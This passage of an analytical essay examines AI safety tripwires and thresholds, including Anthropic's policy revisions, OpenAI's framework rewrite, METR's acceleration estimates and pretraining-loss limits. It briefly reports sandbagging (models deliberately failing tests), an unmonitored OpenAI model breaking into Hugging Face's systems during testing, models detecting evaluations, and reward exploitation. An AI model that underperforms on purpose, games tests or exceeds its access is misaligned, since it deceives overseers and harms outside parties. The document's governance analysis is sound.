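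A company can respond to early warnings with steps that are less disruptive than a pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would trigger a pause. At the lower level, a company might report the result, hire security staff and begin building safeguards. It would have to pause only at the higher level, so the lower alarm could be wrong fairly often without doing much harm.

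### Other kinds of threshold

Karnofsky's tripwires are *capability thresholds*, the most common type in companies' safety frameworks. There are several alternatives.

| Kind of threshold | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|
| Precursor capability | A model can reason about how people oversee it |
| Risk | Releasing a model adds more than one in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people |
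| Outcome | A model makes possible a specific kind of attack that would not be possible without it |
| Training compute | A developer uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model |
| Broad capability | A model reaches a set score on any of several general benchmarks |

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, define precursor capabilities as skills that a more dangerous ability requires. They compare an AI to a thief who has to pick locks to rob a vault, and needs good hand-eye coordination to pick locks. Similarly, a model can't reason about the need to undermine human oversight unless it can reason that people can affect it. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a summary of this work by their organisation, Apollo Research, argues that such skills would give clearer and earlier warnings than current thresholds.

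The main weakness is that a skill thought to be indispensable may not be, just as a chess champion turned out not to need a grandmaster's judgment. A thief with a powerful drill doesn't need to pick locks. The most basic precursors are also too common to be useful as alarms, just as good hand-eye coordination is too common to identify thieves. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes an official standard for precursors but admits that experts may not agree on them, and that an international standard usually takes about three years. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that time. He suggests starting with the parts that companies already agree on.

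Risk thresholds deal directly with what people care about, the probability and severity of harm. American aviation guidance, for example, allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing. Risk thresholds can use the same units for every danger, so they can also show that a company is spending too much on one and too little on another.

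Aviation has decades of accidents to learn from, but AI developers have very little data on catastrophes. They would have to rely on risk models and expert opinion, and they have an incentive to estimate low. Agreeing on an acceptable level of risk is also hard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework a zero on quantifying risk tolerance because the framework attaches no probabilities to specific risks.

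Outcome-based thresholds start from a list of intolerable outcomes and the ways someone might use a model to cause them. Meta took this approach in 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's brief, an advantage is that it focuses on scenarios that stay relevant as models change, and on harmful uses of abilities that also have good ones. But the list may leave out the attack that happens. The tests also depend on whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack, so a company could excuse its own model because a competitor's is just as dangerous. Koessler and colleagues raise a similar problem with measuring added risk. If each company counts its competitors' expected models as part of the baseline, all of them may behave recklessly.

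Training compute is much easier to measure, and a developer can predict it before training starts, when there is no model to steal or misuse. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. However, better methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that it used no more than 10²⁶ operations for most of its frontier models, and often considerably less. The US threshold would not have covered many of them. backslashN calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres.

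A broad capability threshold has the best chance of catching a danger that nobody thought to list. METR's template includes one for companies well behind the leaders. If a model reaches a set score on any of several tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the company has to start more demanding tests for specific dangers. The initial tests are easy to run, and scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. But the company can't tell from a high score which safeguards it needs, and a model may be much better at one dangerous task than you would expect from its average score.

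The choice of a broad measure also matters. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes one based on how well a model predicts text. However, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 performed about the same on this kind of measure, although their capability scores were 127 and 149.

These thresholds work better together. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely. They would use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions about building and releasing models. Precursor tests could give an earlier warning, and a broad threshold could catch models whose developers had no reason to suspect a particular danger.

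### Tasks that outsiders can check

Capability thresholds can be vague. An early version of OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and Pistillo reports criticism that reasonable observers could disagree about its meaning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says thresholds should be specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to reach the same conclusion. A single vivid task comes much closer to meeting that standard. People with no technical training can understand a report that four of 30 volunteers completed a laboratory procedure with a model's help and none did without it.

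Publicly naming the task and the pass mark in advance also makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result, because everyone can see if the company later changes the mark. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that a risk is acceptable.

People usually object to famous tasks because developers train for them. Teams wanted to pass the milestone tasks, and narrow systems did so without the wider ability that people expected. A tripwire task can also produce false alarms if a model has memorised similar problems. But a company may want its model to fail, because passing would mean expensive safeguards or a delay. It could train the model to do badly on the published task while leaving the dangerous ability almost untouched. A model might even fail on purpose, which is called *sandbagging*, a skill that Pistillo and Stix list among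 the precursors to scheming.

A company can publish the capability, the type of task and the pass mark while outside testers keep the exact problems secret. The public then has to trust the testers, but that is better than trusting the company. The testers also need permission to train the model further, since a little extra training may bring back an ability that the company has trained it not to show. They can also compare the published task with new versions that are equally difficult. If the model fails the published task but passes the new versions, somebody has probably trained it to fail the published one.

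## What happened as models neared the companies' tripwires

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each strengthened their safeguards because a model might have reached a tripwire for biological weapons. In 2026, models came close to tripwires for hacking and for automating AI research. By the end of that summer, Anthropic had rewritten its safety policy and OpenAI was rewriting its own.

### Biology

In May 2025 Anthropic turned on a set of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) for its model Claude Opus 4. They are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include *classifiers*, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In July 2025 OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent the company's first "High" rating for biological and chemical risk, which also triggered extra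 safeguards.

Neither company had shown that its model was dangerous. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some models had clearly approached a threshold, but that it did not know whether they had passed it. It said it had added the safeguards as a precaution. The safeguards turned out to be feasible at a reasonable cost.

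The tripwires worked less well as public evidence. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the results to persuade governments and competitors to act. By February 2026 this had mostly not happened. Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing these tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

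The quick tests had the same weakness as chess, because a system could pass them without the wider ability that people cared about. But the biology tests never produced a result clear enough to persuade anyone outside the company, whereas many people concluded more from Deep Blue's win than it proved.

Anthropic had already loosened its testing rules in 2024. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the changes since the first version of September 2023, which called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large one should be. It also began allowing six months of improvements between full evaluations instead of three, to give its teams time to develop better tests. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months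 and 3.2-fold in six. The longer interval therefore gave the company less warning, though its tests may have improved.

In the same update, Anthropic stopped using tests fixed in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Instead, it asked its staff to argue from all the evidence that a model was far enough from the threshold. This makes a company less likely to miss a danger because of an outdated test, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model has failed.

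### The promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the new policy with the old one.

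| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | No general promise to pause |
| Stopping states from stealing the model | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Informing the public | Reports on models and safeguards | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

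Anthropic made the change mainly because it thought one company's pause might not make the world safer. If the more careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and those who stopped would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic also thought that some future safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The think tank RAND had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic didn't expect much help from governments either, because they had become more interested in competitiveness.

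The old policy also gave a company a reason not to announce that it had crossed a high threshold, because announcing it might have meant having to stop work, whereas nobody at IBM had a reason to hide a win at chess.

Holden Karnofsky, who made the general case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund report that he acknowledges the version's biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause. He stresses how much effort the ASL-3 safeguards took and says that sufficient regulation "isn't looking likely".

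Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use an escape clause when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. The second option would tempt the company to claim that its own models added little risk. They prefer the third because it is honest about what the company would really do.

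The escape clause made the old promise weaker than many people believed. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say that many people thought the promise was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

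Critics can reply that Anthropic dropped the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep. Anthropic's account largely supports them on the timing. The company kept the commitments it could meet, and rewrote the policy before its models reached levels requiring safeguards it might be unable to build alone. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks and may follow. Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

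Version 3.0 is better than a promise Anthropic would have broken, because it is more honest, but the change weakens Karnofsky's argument that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can accept the same tripwire. If a company can withdraw the commitment as the danger approaches, people who were worried gain little from the agreement.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that have crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has clear evidence of a significant lead over its competitors. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safeguards, which Anthropic says it will match. It admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

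Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, Anthropic says it may consider a pause in other situations too. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, ask for an outside review of a risk report. Version 3.4 reduced access to unredacted reports inside the company. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

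### Hacking

None of the four capability thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy covers hacking. The earlier policy mentioned hacking only as an ability under assessment, and version 3.0 removed that mention, perhaps because Anthropic thought hacking was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later, the company limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking, although none of its thresholds required this.

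In June 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them. One of Karnofsky's proposed tripwires measures how much a model speeds up the discovery of valuable flaws. A company using only that test might have missed the jump, which matters because an attacker can do a lot of damage by exploiting flaws that others have already found.

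OpenAI did have a tripwire for hacking. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the document it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI paused work on Astra and announced that it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the models the company was building.

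Meanwhile, during testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning on its more capable models. The monitoring system checks every token a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing needed, a substantial burden for a company short of chips.

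Frameworks like OpenAI's were designed mainly around the decision to release a model, but the breach showed that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Testing a milestone system such as Deep Blue carried no such danger, because the worst it could do in a practice game was lose. OpenAI had also relied on its own estimate of the model's ability to decide whether to monitor it, so one mistake in that estimate left the company with neither a warning nor a safeguard.

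By November, OpenAI was selling GPT-6 Astra to the public. The tripwire had allowed some time for new safeguards, but it had delayed the release only briefly.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI research more often than any other. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would cross the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it dramatically accelerated progress. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold. Anthropic reworded it in April and again in July, admitting that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

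A model meets the July version if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the rate of AI progress doubles, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each used to grow threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold.

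Some of the rewording may be reasonable, as it was for Hofstadter to change his mind about chess when he learned more about it. But Hofstadter did not have to do anything burdensome if chess turned out to require intelligence, whereas the lower threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Models would quite probably have reached that threshold by late 2026, since OpenAI said in September that it had an automated research intern. Anthropic removed it and kept a higher one, so the warning would come later. The policy says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

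In May, an outside review by METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's first risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions were crude, and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. The report also left out the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

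METR then studied the question from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but was given free use of Anthropic's models.

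The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
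| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

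Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was slightly below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already.

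A confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the best available measurement can't show whether Anthropic's tripwire has been crossed. The organisers of the 2014 Turing test event had a similar problem, because Eugene Goostman's 33% was too close to their 30% pass mark to mean much, though the consequences in that case were trivial.

Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

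Her argument also implies that the threshold comes late. Take Anthropic's example, and suppose that computing power keeps growing threefold a year. To reach an 81-fold gain, algorithms have to improve 27-fold a year instead of threefold, which is three times the old rate because 27 is 3 × 3 × 3. Researchers find better algorithms by working and by running experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

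rate of improvement in algorithms ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times as much research labour. Cotra's range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about twelve times, although METR's criticism of the earlier survey gives reason to doubt such reports. If Cotra is roughly right, AI had transformed the work of Anthropic's researchers well before overall progress doubled. Measuring a doubling also takes months of results from new models, so anybody who waits for that measurement will learn of the change after it has happened.

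Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers accelerate. This is a dilemma, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could worsen the danger the tripwire is meant to control. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. The public milestones were much easier to examine. Anyone can replay Deep Blue's games, and outside researchers found KataGo's weakness because they could run the program themselves.

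Under the current policy, Anthropic would have to pause after crossing the threshold only if one of the two conditions about competitors also held. Its plans for that level include stronger security research, detailed records of all important AI development work and outside review of its risk reports. Although no binding promise required it, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Six weeks is a short delay, in which time horizons would grow by about 30% if they double every 3.6 months.

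### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another kind of threshold. It is based on *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. *Pretraining loss* measures how well the model can then predict text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

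A lower loss is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of 40% every time would have a loss of 0.92, and one that gave it 50% would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity*, another form of the same measure, is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a sample of the company's code that had been kept out of their training. He expects transformative new abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a better method than reading a model's written reasoning.

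OpenAI may reach that range soon. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of the debate by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, the next models would enter the range in about two and a half months and leave it after four. At the older rate, they would have taken about a year and a half to enter it.

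Loss has some advantages as a tripwire. Like other broad measures, it might warn of a danger nobody has thought to test for, and it doesn't reach its limit as quickly as most benchmarks do. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which matters because OpenAI's experience in the summer showed that a model can be dangerous during later training and testing.

But a limit on loss isn't tied to any particular harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

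Comparing different companies' models is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it into two, their losses per token are 1 and 0.5. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character on the same text, but they would have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

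Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed Pachocki's openness, published the losses of Anthropic's own models and agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be. He objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below, which 机器之心 takes from his article, illustrate this. The losses of the two companies' models are not comparable.

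| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Claude models had almost the same loss, but the last scored more than ten points above the first. A limit of 0.89 for OpenAI's models would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. A measure that barely changes while ability rises can't safely be the only tripwire. But Pachocki had not proposed using it alone, so the objection is weaker against his proposal.

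Kaplan also warns that companies could easily distort the measure. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a developer could raise the loss in ways that hardly affect the finished product. To make a model look worse on a broad index of abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse model or lie about the results, and auditors are more likely to catch a lie.

His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Intensive training on a task with a badly designed reward can teach a model to exploit that reward. Anthropic gave four recent models an automated test for misaligned behaviour, and those with stronger pretraining did better. Scores improved from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan partly admits.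 The test covered only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

OpenAI has found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. This creates an opposing danger, because such models are harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

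Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures, including a capability index measured after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. That access matters because a company's strongest model may not be released. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model.

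Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period of some days after a company trains a new model, before its researchers use the model to develop the next one. Evaluators could run quick tests in that time, but METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks.
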